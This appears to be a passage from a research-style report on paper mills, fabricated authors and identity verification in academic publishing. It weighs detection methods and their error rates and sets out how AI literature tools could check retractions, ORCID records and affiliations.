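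AI conferences that use OpenReview treat university email addresses in nearly the opposite way. At ECCV 2026, for example, a new profile with a university email address skips moderation, although nearly all the impostors OpenReview found had one. A fake reviewer can judge other people's work, which is a more specific danger than arXiv faces, so conferences have at least as much reason to ask for a second piece of evidence.

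A third approach is a central list of real researchers. *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026) describes opensci.id, a registry that Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications is building to link valid researchers to their affiliations and publications. If a manuscript's authors don't match anyone in the registry, a journal can examine the paper more closely.

This would help against invented people, but matching names would do little against impersonation. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol discovered a fake paper under his name in the *Journal of Digital Health Implementation*. A registry would presumably include Topol, so the name on the paper would match a real researcher. To catch the fake, the journal would have to ask Topol to sign in. But the journal seems to have been part of the scam, so it had no reason to ask him. The journal and its publisher vanished within hours of Topol's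 public warning.

### Objections

Stronger checks could exclude honest researchers who have no university account. Lloyd warns that publishers could replace an integrity problem with an exclusion problem unless early-career and unaffiliated researchers have equivalent ways to verify their identity. Stronger checks can also affect researchers with affiliations. Lloyd told the SSP panel that many researchers in India have several affiliations and prefer to use a single personal email address.

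The usual solution is to have an editor check these people directly. This is fair only if the check is about as quick as the standard route. Suppose a journal receives 2,000 submissions a year and a tenth of the corresponding authors need a 15-minute call. The calls would take 50 hours, plus the time to arrange them. A large publisher can provide staff for this, but a volunteer editor may not have the time, which would leave these people without a usable alternative.

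arXiv's new rule shows what can happen when the standard route doesn't fit. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that the endorsement requirement puts people outside established networks at a disadvantage. The researcher had disclosed a disability and requested an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes that arXiv accept such papers provisionally and review them internally. arXiv's defenders can answer that unendorsed authors may still submit to journals or post papers on their own websites, and that moderators can't review every newcomer. Neither alternative gives an author the same quick access to arXiv's readers, however, so the exclusion is real even if it is justified.

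Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. A journal that collects passport scans has to protect them, and authors may not want a publisher, or a government that can put pressure on it, to hold their documents. STM and Heard both recommend collecting as little data as possible. A journal could have a specialised service check the document and confirm only that the name matches, though the author must still trust that service with the document. BIIA's *VeriMe and Signals Partner on Next Gen Identity Proofing for Researchers* describes VeriMe, a cooperative set up to offer identity checks with privacy as a priority. Lloyd says that using government documents in editorial systems still needs research and testing, so it makes sense for publishers to keep it optional.

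Some researchers have good reasons to hide their names from readers. A critic of a powerful colleague might lose a job, and a legal name can reveal a change of gender or a past marriage. Journals could still verify these authors privately and print a pen name, as long as they tell readers that it is one. A university can protect them further by confirming that a user belongs there without giving the publisher a name. STM points out that the university can keep a log of each sign-in, so it could still investigate any misuse. That log may not reassure a whistleblower whose complaint is about the university itself.

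A single registry such as opensci.id could also spread an error about a researcher to every journal. Its operator would decide who counts as a "valid" researcher, and Dominy doesn't explain how opensci.id would do this. The article calls the registry independent, although Gore works for a publisher. Supporters could argue that a shared database lets people correct mistakes in one place and spares them from proving their identity to each journal. The plan to flag unmatched authors for scrutiny, not reject them, also limits the harm. ORCID's approach would still be less risky because many organisations each confirm what they know, so no single body could remove all of a researcher's evidence.

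Finally, fraud may move to journals that don't check. Ralph Youngen of the American Chemical Society stressed at the SSP panel that publishers were not agreeing to act together. Competition law gives them reason to be careful about such agreements, so they can't easily adopt a common rule to remove the disadvantage of being first to check. Some authors do accept more questions when posting preprints, though. Youngen found that many preprint servers flag Gmail addresses and ask for an institutional one, which he had not seen any publisher do.

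Lloyd replies that paper mills depend on cheap, automated identities, so even small extra costs could make some of their business unprofitable. This is plausible for mills that sell citations and reviews through invented people. Mills that sell authorship would lose less, since their customers already have real identities. Moving to a laxer journal hurts a mill only if its customers value that journal less. Many buyers mainly want a paper in a journal listed by Scopus, so the effect would depend partly on whether Scopus kept listing journals that don't check identities.

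On balance, the objections are good reasons not to require passports or one central registry, but they are weaker against extra checks for people who will judge other researchers' papers. A journal has far fewer guest editors than authors, so it is practical to call each guest editor.

### What a check would have to leave behind

An AI research assistant can use a publisher's check only if the publisher makes the result public in a form that software can read. A label that just says "verified" would not be enough, because it could refer to a passport, an e-mail address or a job. For an imaginary author, a useful record might contain the following:

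| Item | Example | Why a tool needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | The author's authenticated ORCID iD | To connect the check to the right author |
| Claim | Works at Roskilde University | To avoid treating proof of one claim as proof of another |
| Method | Sign-in through the university | To judge how strong the evidence is |
| Checker | The journal's publisher | To know who is responsible for the result |
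| Date | 3 March 2026 | To compare the check with the date of the paper |
| Result | Confirmed, failed or not checked | To avoid mistaking missing data for a failed check |

The last row would avoid the ambiguity of Crossref's "false" label for ORCID iDs. The record doesn't have to include a passport number, a date of birth or a private e-mail address. Reviewers' names are usually confidential, so the journal could state how many people reviewed the paper and how many of them it had verified.

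No publisher is known to release a record like this. Wiley comes close to having the necessary data. According to *Research Exchange Release Notes* (2026), Wiley's submission system has an "Author Identity Verification" feature, which since March 2026 has also shown how many manuscripts each author submitted to Wiley journals in the past 12 months. Only Wiley's screeners can see that figure. Editorial Manager likewise shows its ratings to editors, not readers.

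SSP (2025) includes a vendor's description of another tool, RIC, which checks authors, editors and reviewers and records the checks in machine-readable XML. This file would solve the technical part of the problem if the publisher included it in the paper's public metadata, but the vendor doesn't promise that.

Publishing the results would create a new opportunity for fraud, because a predatory journal could mark all its invented authors as verified. Crossref would not correct this, so a tool would have to check who made the claim. A university's confirmation in an ORCID record is better in this respect because the university doesn't profit from publishing the paper. ORCID also planned to include verified e-mail domains in the summary that software can request from its database. For now, these entries provide more information about an author's identity than publishers' statements about their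 own checks.

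## How reliably can software detect fake authors and paper-mill papers?

Software can find papers that deserve a closer look, but it also flags many honest ones, and most methods test the paper rather than the people named on it. Publishers rarely release the results of their identity checks, so researchers have looked for signs of paper mills in a paper's wording, citations and metadata, and in its authors' earlier collaborations.

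Researchers need papers whose origin they already know (the ground truth) to measure a detector's errors. Nobody has a reliable collection of such papers for paper mills, so studies use retracted papers or lists of suspicious ones, both of which are incomplete. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* reports that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers remained uncorrected after researchers had identified them. A study that treats every unretracted paper as honest will therefore misclassify many of them.

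### Wording

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse and a co-author of the GIJN article, developed the Problematic Paper Screener, which scans 130 million papers every week for nine types of clue. The best known is the tortured phrase, which appears when somebody runs a copied paper through a paraphrasing tool to hide the plagiarism. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, gives examples such as "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". Besançon argues that these are not ordinary language mistakes, because researchers who write in a second language still know the standard terms of their field.

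A person has to confirm each flag. Besançon, for example, expects the screener to flag that essay because it quotes so many tortured phrases. One scan found 47,581 IEEE papers with problems, of which 6,583 contained tortured phrases. Some clues are indirect, such as a reference to another suspicious paper, so the larger figure is not a count of fake papers. Neither figure comes with an error rate. The screener's phrase search also misses any paper that uses the right terms, as a modern language model normally does when it rewords a text.

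Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a program to recognise less obvious patterns. They collected 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had labelled as paper-mill products and the same number of presumably honest ones. They used most of these to train BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. It reads only the title and abstract, estimates for each sentence how likely it is to come from a mill, and averages the results. The researchers then tested it on papers it had not seen:

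| Source of the mill papers | Mill papers caught | Presumably honest papers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4%) |
| Lists by volunteer investigators | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (1%) |

The honest papers were atypical, however. To keep out undetected mill papers, the researchers chose most of them from four leading journals, including *Cell*, or from countries with hardly any retractions for paper-mill activity, such as Sweden and Taiwan. A mill paper is easier to tell from an article in *Cell* than from an honest but routine study at a provincial hospital, so the program may flag ordinary honest papers much more often than the table suggests.

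When the researchers ran the program on 2.6 million cancer papers, it flagged 36% of those with a first author in China and 2% of those with one in the United States. Paper mills have many customers in China, but the program may also have learned to recognise how Chinese researchers write, since they wrote only 5% of the honest papers in the main dataset. Scancar and colleagues find it reassuring that 90% of the mill papers the program missed were Chinese, compared with 47% of all test papers. But mill papers made up half the test papers and probably included nearly all the Chinese ones. If so, about nine in ten mill papers were Chinese, and we would expect the same share among the missed ones whether or not the program is biased.

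The program covers only research articles about cancer. It also recognises only patterns like those of the mills in its training data, so it could miss papers from a mill with a different style.

### Co-author networks

Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, studied authors rather than texts. People who buy places on the same paper will probably never publish together again, whereas an ordinary researcher's co-authors often also work with each other.

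The clustering coefficient measures this difference as the share of possible pairs of a researcher's co-authors that have published together. Suppose a researcher publishes 20 papers in a year, each with four people who appear on none of the others. The 80 co-authors could form 3,160 pairs, but only 120 have shared a paper, so the coefficient is about 0.04. The coefficient is 1 for a doctoral student whose eight co-authors have all published with one another.

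Porter and McIntosh used Dimensions, a database owned by their employer, Digital Science. They selected people who had been publishing for less than ten years, had more than 20 papers in one calendar year, and had a rare co-authorship pattern with no senior mentor at its centre. They then kept only those in the largest group connected by shared papers. This left 2,056 people for 2020 to 2022.

No list of known buyers exists, so the researchers compared their results with those of the Problematic Paper Screener. The selected people appeared on 10% of 3,739 suspicious papers and on 1.2% of randomly chosen ones. When the researchers included anyone who had published with a selected person, the figures rose to 37% and 16%.

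This shows that the two methods pick up related activity, but the network method misses nine in ten of the suspicious papers. The wider version finds more but also links one in six randomly chosen papers to someone suspicious, and Porter and McIntosh consider it too broad for judging papers. Even that version matched only 25% of the suspicious papers by Chinese authors, compared with 94% of those by Saudi authors. Porter and McIntosh suggest some mills sell a whole paper to one team, which leaves no unusual network. The method also can't flag a student who buys a single authorship to graduate, because it looks for people with more than 20 papers in a year.

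### Citations

Adrian Barnett, a statistician who also worked on the cancer classifier, led a citation study that appeared as a preprint in May 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. The team ran the classifier on 33,159 papers from 20 molecular oncology journals (许悦, 2026, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*). It flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years, but fewer people read them. They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers.

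The text classifier decided which papers counted as suspicious, so these results don't provide a second detector with its own error rates. If the classifier wrongly flags honest papers on a fashionable topic, those papers will still cite one another. The low readership is harder to explain that way. Adam Day, who runs the detection company Clear Skies, raised the problem of false positives, and Barnett replied that some genuine papers among so many would not change the overall trend. Barnett's reply holds if the errors are random, but not if they are concentrated in one topic or country.

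Citation links to retracted papers are another possible signal. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 416 paper-mill papers retracted in 2022. About 42% of them cited another retracted paper or were cited by one, so a check for such links would have missed the other 58%. This and other earlier studies looked back at papers already retracted, so they didn't test whether the links could predict retractions.

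Citation patterns can also reveal journals that artificially raise one another's citation counts. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) tested ways to find them, using journals that Clarivate had penalised for the practice as a benchmark. The strictest rule flagged 9 of the 28 penalised journals and about 680 (2.3%) of all 29,611 journals examined. Some of the other flagged journals may also be doing this, but nobody knows how many.

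A program can also check whether the papers in a reference list exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Some of these papers may come from mills. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* mentions two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references between them. But only 246 of the 2,564 affected papers had three or more fabricated references, and an honest author who let a chatbot compile the list could easily end up with one or two.

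### Metadata

Metadata searches usually start with one suspicious detail and look for other papers that share it. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) examined 120 publications connected to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, a suspected paper mill. They appeared in 56 journals, mostly established ones, and had a median of 41 citations. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reported that a later analysis found nearly 2,000 papers on which at least one co-author named the network.

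E-mail addresses can work the same way, as they did for Tanu.pro. The blog post *the papers are coming from inside house* (2021) connected 33 papers through single-use addresses at the Chinese provider 163. The addresses began with abbreviations of "doctor" and "manu", perhaps because the mill wanted to keep its clients' orders separate.

Software can also check a record for contradictions, such as a publication date years before the DOI was registered. Besançon describes "sneaked references", which appear in the metadata sent to Crossref but not in the paper itself. They raise citation counts, and a checker can find them by comparing the reference list in the metadata with the one in the paper.

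None of these searches has a measured error rate. Searching for a shared detail can quickly expose the rest of a known mill's papers, but it has to start from a paper already under suspicion.

### Papers and people

Only the network method looks directly at authors, and it would not have found Beatriz Ychussie:

| Method | What it flags | Would it have caught Ychussie? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tortured phrases | A paper | Only if the list included terms like "Schrödingerean predator-prey system" |
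| Trained text classifier | A paper | Only after training on similar mathematics papers |
| Co-author network | An author's profile in a database | No, because she had only four papers |
| Citation pattern | A paper, a journal or a group of papers | Possibly, because the mill's papers cited one another |
| Shared metadata | A group of papers | Not by her Gmail address alone |

Even the network method tests how somebody publishes, not whether they exist. It is better suited to finding real people who buy many places.

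### What a flag means when fraud is rare

The likelihood that a flagged paper is fake depends on how common mill papers are, and estimates vary widely. Day estimates that mills produced up to 2% of the works published in 2022, and closer to 3% in biology and medicine, according to GIJN. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found that 2% to 46% of papers were suspicious, depending on the journal. Porter and McIntosh, among others, quote 2% as the share of all submissions, although that was the lowest figure for any journal.

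The cancer classifier flagged 9.87% of the literature, but that figure includes honest papers flagged by mistake. If the classifier catches 87% of mill papers and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones, mill papers would make up about 7% of the literature. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest papers, the share would be about 10%, and if it wrongly flags 9%, only about 1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often the classifier flags ordinary honest papers, which the tests didn't measure well.

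Here is an illustrative example. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 papers come from mills, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Mill papers | Honest papers | Share of flagged papers from mills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 200 | 9,800 | – |
| Flagged by one detector | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Flagged by two independent detectors | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

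Nearly three quarters of the 670 papers the detector flags are genuine. Genuine papers outnumber paper-mill papers 49 to 1, so even its low error rate produces many false positives.

If a second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, it would wrongly flag only 5% of the 490 honest papers, or about 25. Mill papers would then make up 87% of the papers flagged by both detectors. But requiring both flags would also raise the number of missed mill papers from 20 to 38.

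Real detectors seldom make independent mistakes. Several programs could flag the same honest paper for related reasons, since a young team writing on a crowded topic may use stock phrases, cite other flagged papers on that topic and have authors who haven't worked together before. Programs trained on the same retractions will also tend to make the same mistakes. If the second detector in our example was similar to the first and therefore wrongly flagged 40% of the 490 papers, 196 would remain. Mill papers would then make up 45% of the papers flagged twice, instead of 87%.

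The same calculation applies to the published methods. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of their flagged papers would come from mills if mills wrote 10% of the cancer literature. If mills wrote 3%, the share would fall to about 40%. For the network method, a rough guess is that about one in six papers with a selected author would come from a mill, assuming that mills wrote 2% of all papers and that the 3,739 suspicious papers are typical of mill papers. The true figure could be higher, because the method targets sold authorship and many of the suspicious papers may involve other kinds of fraud.

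### False accusations

In the example, the 490 wrongly flagged papers would involve 2,450 authorships if each had five authors. A journal might delay these papers or question the authors' universities, and some editors would treat the flag as proof.

Common names are especially likely to cause errors in methods that track individual people. If a database merges two researchers called Wei Zhang into one profile, it will show many papers and two groups of co-authors who never work together. Porter and McIntosh looked for much the same pattern. They acknowledge that the profiles in Dimensions are not completely accurate and say that their method should prompt an investigation rather than a judgment.

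Impersonation also makes it harder to tell who wrote a paper. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* reports that one researcher cited in the plagiarised SSRN preprints suspects that someone with an identically spelled name impersonated him.

Language models use some names, such as Elena Vasquez, unusually often. A tool that treated these names as suspicious in themselves would flag everything published by a real Elena Vasquez. The name can be a reason to look for her in other sources, but it isn't evidence that she doesn't exist.

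New researchers risk being wrongly flagged because they resemble a paper mill's customers. Porter and McIntosh note that most mill submissions come from people who have never submitted to that journal or never published at all. Honest doctoral students also start without a publication record, so a rule that counts a thin record as a warning sign will flag many of them.

Honest collaborations can look odd too. A statistician may help 20 unrelated medical teams in a year and have a clustering coefficient close to that of someone who often buys authorship. An oncologist and an oceanographer could have a good reason to be on an astronomy paper, such as a shared method for analysing images, although Dominy (2026), in *Authorship-for-Sale*, suggests that this combination should arouse suspicion. Researchers can also share a paper with a buyer without knowing it, if a lead author secretly sells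 places on a genuine study.

Porter and McIntosh propose a proportionate response. If a researcher has a single paper with a suspicious author, the university might only need to tell the researcher about the connection. If the researcher is junior, it could talk to their supervisor and help them request a retraction. It could save formal investigations for senior people with many such papers. Before drawing any conclusion, a journal could ask authors how they met and what each of them contributed.

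### Author-checking products

Several companies sell detection software to publishers. Digital Science's *Authorship integrity*, a page promoting a guide for publishers, says that technology can find evidence while people still make the final decisions. The page advertises a case study from the publisher Sage but includes no accuracy figures. In January 2026 Digital Science announced that it would build its Dimensions Author Check into the editorial systems of Silverchair, a publishing-technology company.

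Other products include Clear Skies' Papermill Alarm, Research Signals' Signals, and Argos, which lets authors check potential collaborators for retractions or misconduct. Wiley says its own detection tool flags up to one in seven submissions. That figure indicates how much work the tool creates for editors, but not how many of the flagged papers are fraudulent. A retraction found through Argos isn't necessarily evidence of misconduct either, because some retractions correct honest mistakes.

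Nobody seems to have published an independent test of any of these products. The 2024 network study is useful evidence for the approach, but its authors work for the company that sells Author Check, and it tested an earlier research method rather than the product. Day, the source of a widely quoted estimate of how many mill papers exist, also sells detection software. A fair test would need a mix of mill papers and ordinary legitimate ones that the companies had never seen, chosen by someone who doesn't sell detection software.

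Three journals of a major publisher are now testing Scancar and colleagues' classifier, but the researchers have not collected data on how well it performs there. Editors never reject a paper on the classifier's result alone. The journals don't tell authors when their paper is flagged, because paper mills could use that information to change their templates. As a result, an honest author whose paper is delayed by a flag can't respond to it.

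### How mills adapt

A mill can easily evade some signals by replacing a paraphrasing tool with a language model, choosing random e-mail addresses, or dropping an affiliation that has attracted attention. Tortured phrases became less common in 2022, which Porter and McIntosh attribute to publishers' screening or to mills' reactions to it. The number of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues flagged also stopped rising after 2022. Mills may have changed their templates, publishers may have taken countermeasures, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

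Software that looks for AI-written text won't fill this gap. Dominy recalls that one detector rated the 1776 US Declaration of Independence as 98.51% AI-generated. Even an accurate detector would flag honest researchers who use a language model to improve their English, a practice Besançon wants journals to treat fairly.

Porter and McIntosh expect co-author networks to remain useful for longer, because a convincing history of collaboration is hard to fake. They may be too optimistic, since a mill with hundreds of customers could assign the same five people to several papers and make them look like a small research group. The mill would have to coordinate orders that now arrive separately, but this seems manageable for a business that already sells discounted bundles.

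When paper mills adapt to detection software, they mainly protect their new papers. They can't remove tortured phrases or shared addresses from papers already in print, so software can still use those signals to detect older papers after they disappear from new submissions.

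## What should an AI literature tool check, and what should it tell the reader?

An AI literature tool should check each claim about an author or institution separately, and tell the reader whether it is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. Many of the checks are simple lookups in public databases. Several tools already look up retractions, but their documentation describes very little checking of authors.

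### What tools and indexes do now

The scholarly index OpenAlex receives author names from publishers and repositories and has to work out which ones refer to the same person. Its *Disambiguation* lists six signals the index uses: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and an ORCID iD, if there is one. OpenAlex would put "J. Schmidt" and a longer version of the name in one profile if both wrote about ketchup production at the same university, but would leave out someone with the same name who studies weasels.

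This method groups papers without checking that a real person wrote them. If a paper mill gives an invented mathematician the same university, field and co-authors on every paper, her papers are easy to group, and her profile may look more consistent than that of a real researcher who has changed jobs.

Grouping papers by author also goes wrong for honest authors. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told users that OpenAlex had linked another 56 million authorships to ORCID iDs and had inherited the mistakes in people's ORCID records. An ORCID record lists a person's papers but doesn't show which author on each paper is that person. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a user reported that OpenAlex's bulk data had the wrong first name for a paper's second author, and that this author's profile seemed to include a biomedical researcher's work.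 Accuracy is also hard to measure across fields. *S2AND* (2021), a test dataset aligned with Semantic Scholar's records, combines eight earlier datasets, partly because existing ones covered narrow parts of the literature, such as only Chinese names or only mathematics papers.

Researchers can correct their own OpenAlex profiles after claiming them. According to OpenAlex's *Authors*, a claim succeeds immediately if the user has a verified e-mail address at a university, research institute or government agency, or signs in with the ORCID iD on the profile. Other users have to send a link to a page that shows their e-mail address, because anyone can type any name into an account. The description of the institutional e-mail route doesn't mention checking the address against the name on the profile, so a claimed profile is weak evidence of identity. Whoever claims a profile can also add up to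 1,000 papers a day to it. Semantic Scholar also lets people claim an author page and add an affiliation, according to OpenReview's guide *Finding and adding a Semantic Scholar URL to your profile*.

AI tools build on these indexes. Elicit searches 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, and updates most of its services weekly. Its help centre has an article on correcting an author's name that the software misread from a PDF, but none of the centre's article titles mention checking authors, affiliations or retractions.

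Other companies describe their handling of retractions in more detail. According to Clarivate's *Retraction awareness*, Web of Science marks retracted papers and gives the reasons, and its AI assistant leaves those papers out of its answers. Clarivate's reference manager, EndNote, warns users when they insert a retracted paper into a manuscript. Covidence, a tool for systematic reviews, shows alerts for retractions, expressions of concern and problematic journals, and refreshes them every 12 hours.

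The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, compared how tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. One was a famous retraction, while the other had attracted only one Retraction Watch post and a brief comment on PubPeer.

| Tool | Famous retraction | Little-known retraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Mentioned it | Mentioned it |
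| Ai2 Scholar QA | Mentioned it | Did not mention it |
| Undermind | Did not mention it | Mentioned it |
| Primo Research Assistant | Did not mention it | Did not mention it |
| Elicit | Mentioned it | Did not find the paper |
| SciSpace | Did not mention it | Found the paper only after heavy filtering |
| scite Assistant | Did not mention it | Used the paper only when Tay forced it to |
| Scopus AI | Left the paper out | Not reported |

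Two papers are far too few to rank the tools, but they show how the tools can fail. Undermind succeeded only when the title in its data began with "RETRACTED". Ai2 Scholar QA seems to have relied on criticism in later papers, which the little-known paper lacked. The databases behind scite and Primo had marked papers as retracted, yet the assistants summarised them without a warning. Tay concludes that tools must carry the retraction status through every step from the search to the finished answer.

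Tools can also miss retractions in uploaded files. The 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM summarised a retracted paper without a warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Even a newer model would find no sign of the retraction in a copy without the stamp. Tay suggests that tools extract the DOI from the file and look it up.

A program, not the language model, should do this lookup and insert the warning. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked nine tools each question about retracted papers twice, the rating of Consensus's answer changed for 19 of 75 questions. A database lookup gives the same result until somebody updates the database.

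### A sequence from cheap to costly

No tool is known to run all the checks below, but each uses a source that already exists. The times are rough guesses.

| Check | Question | What would contradict the record | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOI and venue | Did an agency register the DOI, and does the journal exist? | The journal's serial number belongs to another journal | Seconds |
| Registration date | Does it fit the stated publication date? | Nothing by itself, but a gap of years is a reason to look for the original | Seconds, then minutes |
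| Retraction | Has the publisher withdrawn the paper? | A retraction notice | Seconds |
| ORCID | Did the author sign in, and who added the entries in the record? | The iD belongs to somebody else | Seconds |
| Organisation | Does the affiliation match a ROR record? | The organisation opened after the paper came out | Seconds |
| Person and organisation | Does anything independent connect them? | The real person has publicly disowned the paper | Minutes |
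| Enquiry | Do the university and the person confirm it? | The university has no record of the author, or the person denies writing the paper | Days |

The tool should look up the DOI with Crossref or DataCite rather than rely on a general web search. As Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a language model that searches the web for a non-existent paper may treat it as real because other pages cite it.

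A tool can check the journal against Retraction Watch's Hijacked Journal Checker, which lists journals whose identity somebody has copied. A Scopus listing is reassuring but not conclusive. Scopus had indexed a journal with a fake editorial board and a sham archive, and removed it only after Retraction Watch's reporters asked about it.

Crossref now provides free retraction data from both publishers and Retraction Watch through one service, and a tool needs to check both sources. In a Zotero forum thread, *Retracted articles* (2026), a user described a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted at Crossref in December 2025. Months later Zotero, a reference manager, still showed no warning, and the user suspected that it relied on Retraction Watch's list alone. A tool also has to repeat the check, because a paper may be retracted while a review is under way.

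A tool could filter ORCID iDs the way OpenAlex's *ORCID* describes. OpenAlex ignores an iD if it appears on several authors of the same paper, arrives in a bulk data deposit, or belongs to somebody with an incompatible name. It also records both the iD the publisher supplied and the one OpenAlex assigned to the author, so a program can compare them. If they differ, the most likely explanations are innocent, such as a publisher swapping two co-authors' iDs or a researcher registering twice.

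The order of the checks matters because an early result can make later ones unnecessary. If a journal has retracted a paper for invented data, a tool doing a literature review doesn't need to verify the authors' affiliations.

### Confirmed, unconfirmed and contradicted

Each label should apply to one claim, such as "this author works at Roskilde University", and never to a person as a whole.

| Label | When to use it | What the reader might see |
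| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | A source that is in a position to know, and that the author doesn't control, supports the claim | "The university added this post to the author's ORCID record in March 2026." |
| Unconfirmed | The tool has found no such source either way | "We found no independent confirmation of this affiliation. This is true of most authors." |
| Contradicted | A source in a position to know disagrees | "The university told the journal that this author was not affiliated with it." |

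Neither a published paper nor a ROR match is enough to confirm an affiliation. The reader should be able to open the affiliation's label and see the source, the date, and whether "unconfirmed" means the tool searched without success or didn't search.

A tool should not treat "unconfirmed" as "fake", because most honest authors would get that label for at least one claim. Only one in six authorships in OpenAlex has an ORCID iD, though the share is about four in ten for papers published since 2023. OpenAlex calls a profile without an iD "the normal case".

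A missing iD is weak evidence that an author is invented. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 recent authorships have an iD, and that 20 of the 1,000 belong to invented people, none of whom has one. A tool that flagged every authorship without an iD would flag 600, of which 580 belong to real people, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. That share would be even lower if some of the invented authors had iDs, which a mill can register in minutes.

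Third Iron, whose LibKey service supplies Covidence's alerts, offers a good model for careful wording. Its software marks papers that cite retracted work, and its *About Article Retractions* explains that this doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the citing paper.

"Contradicted" needs even more care because it can damage someone's reputation. OpenAlex once marked about 2,300 papers as retracted that had only received corrections or expressions of concern, as Portenoy (2024) acknowledged when announcing the fix in *Retractions data update*. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, traced the problem to a single yes-or-no field. Crossref's data had been accurate, but OpenAlex had combined several kinds of notice into one. A tool that showed only the word "contradicted" would repeat this mistake, so it should show what the source reported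 and give authors a way to correct it.

### Three records

Here is how the sequence would handle three hypothetical records. The first is a paper uploaded to a repository in 2026 under an invented name and backdated to 2021. The second is by an invented mathematician, much like Beatriz Ychussie but with an ORCID iD and four published papers. The third is the first paper by a real nurse at a small clinic, who has never registered for an iD.

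| Check | Backdated upload | Invented mathematician | Nurse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOI and venue | The DOI works, but the journal's serial number belongs to another journal | Both fine | Both fine |
| Registration date | Nearly five years after the stated publication date | Fits | Fits |
| Retraction | None | None | None |
| ORCID | No iD | An iD with four confirmed papers | No iD |
| Organisation | No match | Matches Roskilde University | No match |
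| Person and organisation | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Outcome | Publication history contradicted | Papers confirmed, affiliation unconfirmed | Paper confirmed, affiliation unconfirmed |

The first two steps of the sequence catch the upload. The late registration would not be enough on its own, but the borrowed serial number shows that the journal's stated identity is false. If a search for the 2021 original also finds nothing, the tool should leave the paper out of its summary and explain why, without needing to decide whether the author exists.

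Nothing in the table contradicts the mathematician's record. A tool that counted passed checks would give her five and the nurse three, although only the nurse exists. A tool therefore shouldn't combine the labels into a single trust score or rank papers lower because their authors are unconfirmed.

Separate labels would at least show a reader that no source connects the mathematician to Roskilde. But they would also show that no source connects the nurse to the clinic, or most other authors to their stated affiliations. Only asking the university and the clinic could distinguish the two cases, and there is no special reason for the tool to suggest doing that for the mathematician. The sequence would therefore probably miss her until a publisher investigated, as happened with Ychussie.

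The label "unconfirmed" is accurate for the nurse and should not count against her. If a review's conclusions depended on her paper, the review team could phone the clinic at a number they had found independently.

### What the checking would cost

A review of 200 papers with six authors each would involve 1,200 claims that an author belongs to a particular institution. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take 40 hours. If software handled 95% of the claims and a person spent ten minutes on each of the other 60, the manual work would fall to 10 hours.

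The saving depends almost entirely on that 5%. If software left 20% of the claims open, the 240 remaining ones would take 40 hours and the automation would save nothing. If it left open every author without an iD, at the rate for recent papers, 720 claims would take 120 hours. Even an iD usually doesn't confirm an affiliation, because universities have confirmed so few of them. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the software, since two minutes by hand wouldn't settle the hard cases either.)

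So 5% is realistic only if the tool leaves most affiliations unconfirmed and sends a person only the ones that matter. In this example, 60 claims cover every author on ten papers. A reviewer could reasonably spend the ten hours on the ten papers that the conclusions depend on most, plus any contradictions the software found elsewhere.

False contradictions would add to the work. If the software wrongly contradicted 1% of the 1,200 claims, a single review would cast doubt on 12 honest people, and somebody would have to investigate each case before publishing anything about it.

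Enquiries would also take up other people's time. If 500 review teams each sent 60 in a month, universities and authors would have to answer 30,000 e-mails, many of them about the same researchers. Universities could avoid most of this work by adding employment entries to ORCID, which anyone can check without writing to the university.

### Should tools check claims instead of people?

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that AI research agents should link each important claim in a report to the specific evidence for it. They propose four measures: how many claims have such a link, whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort it takes a reader to check.

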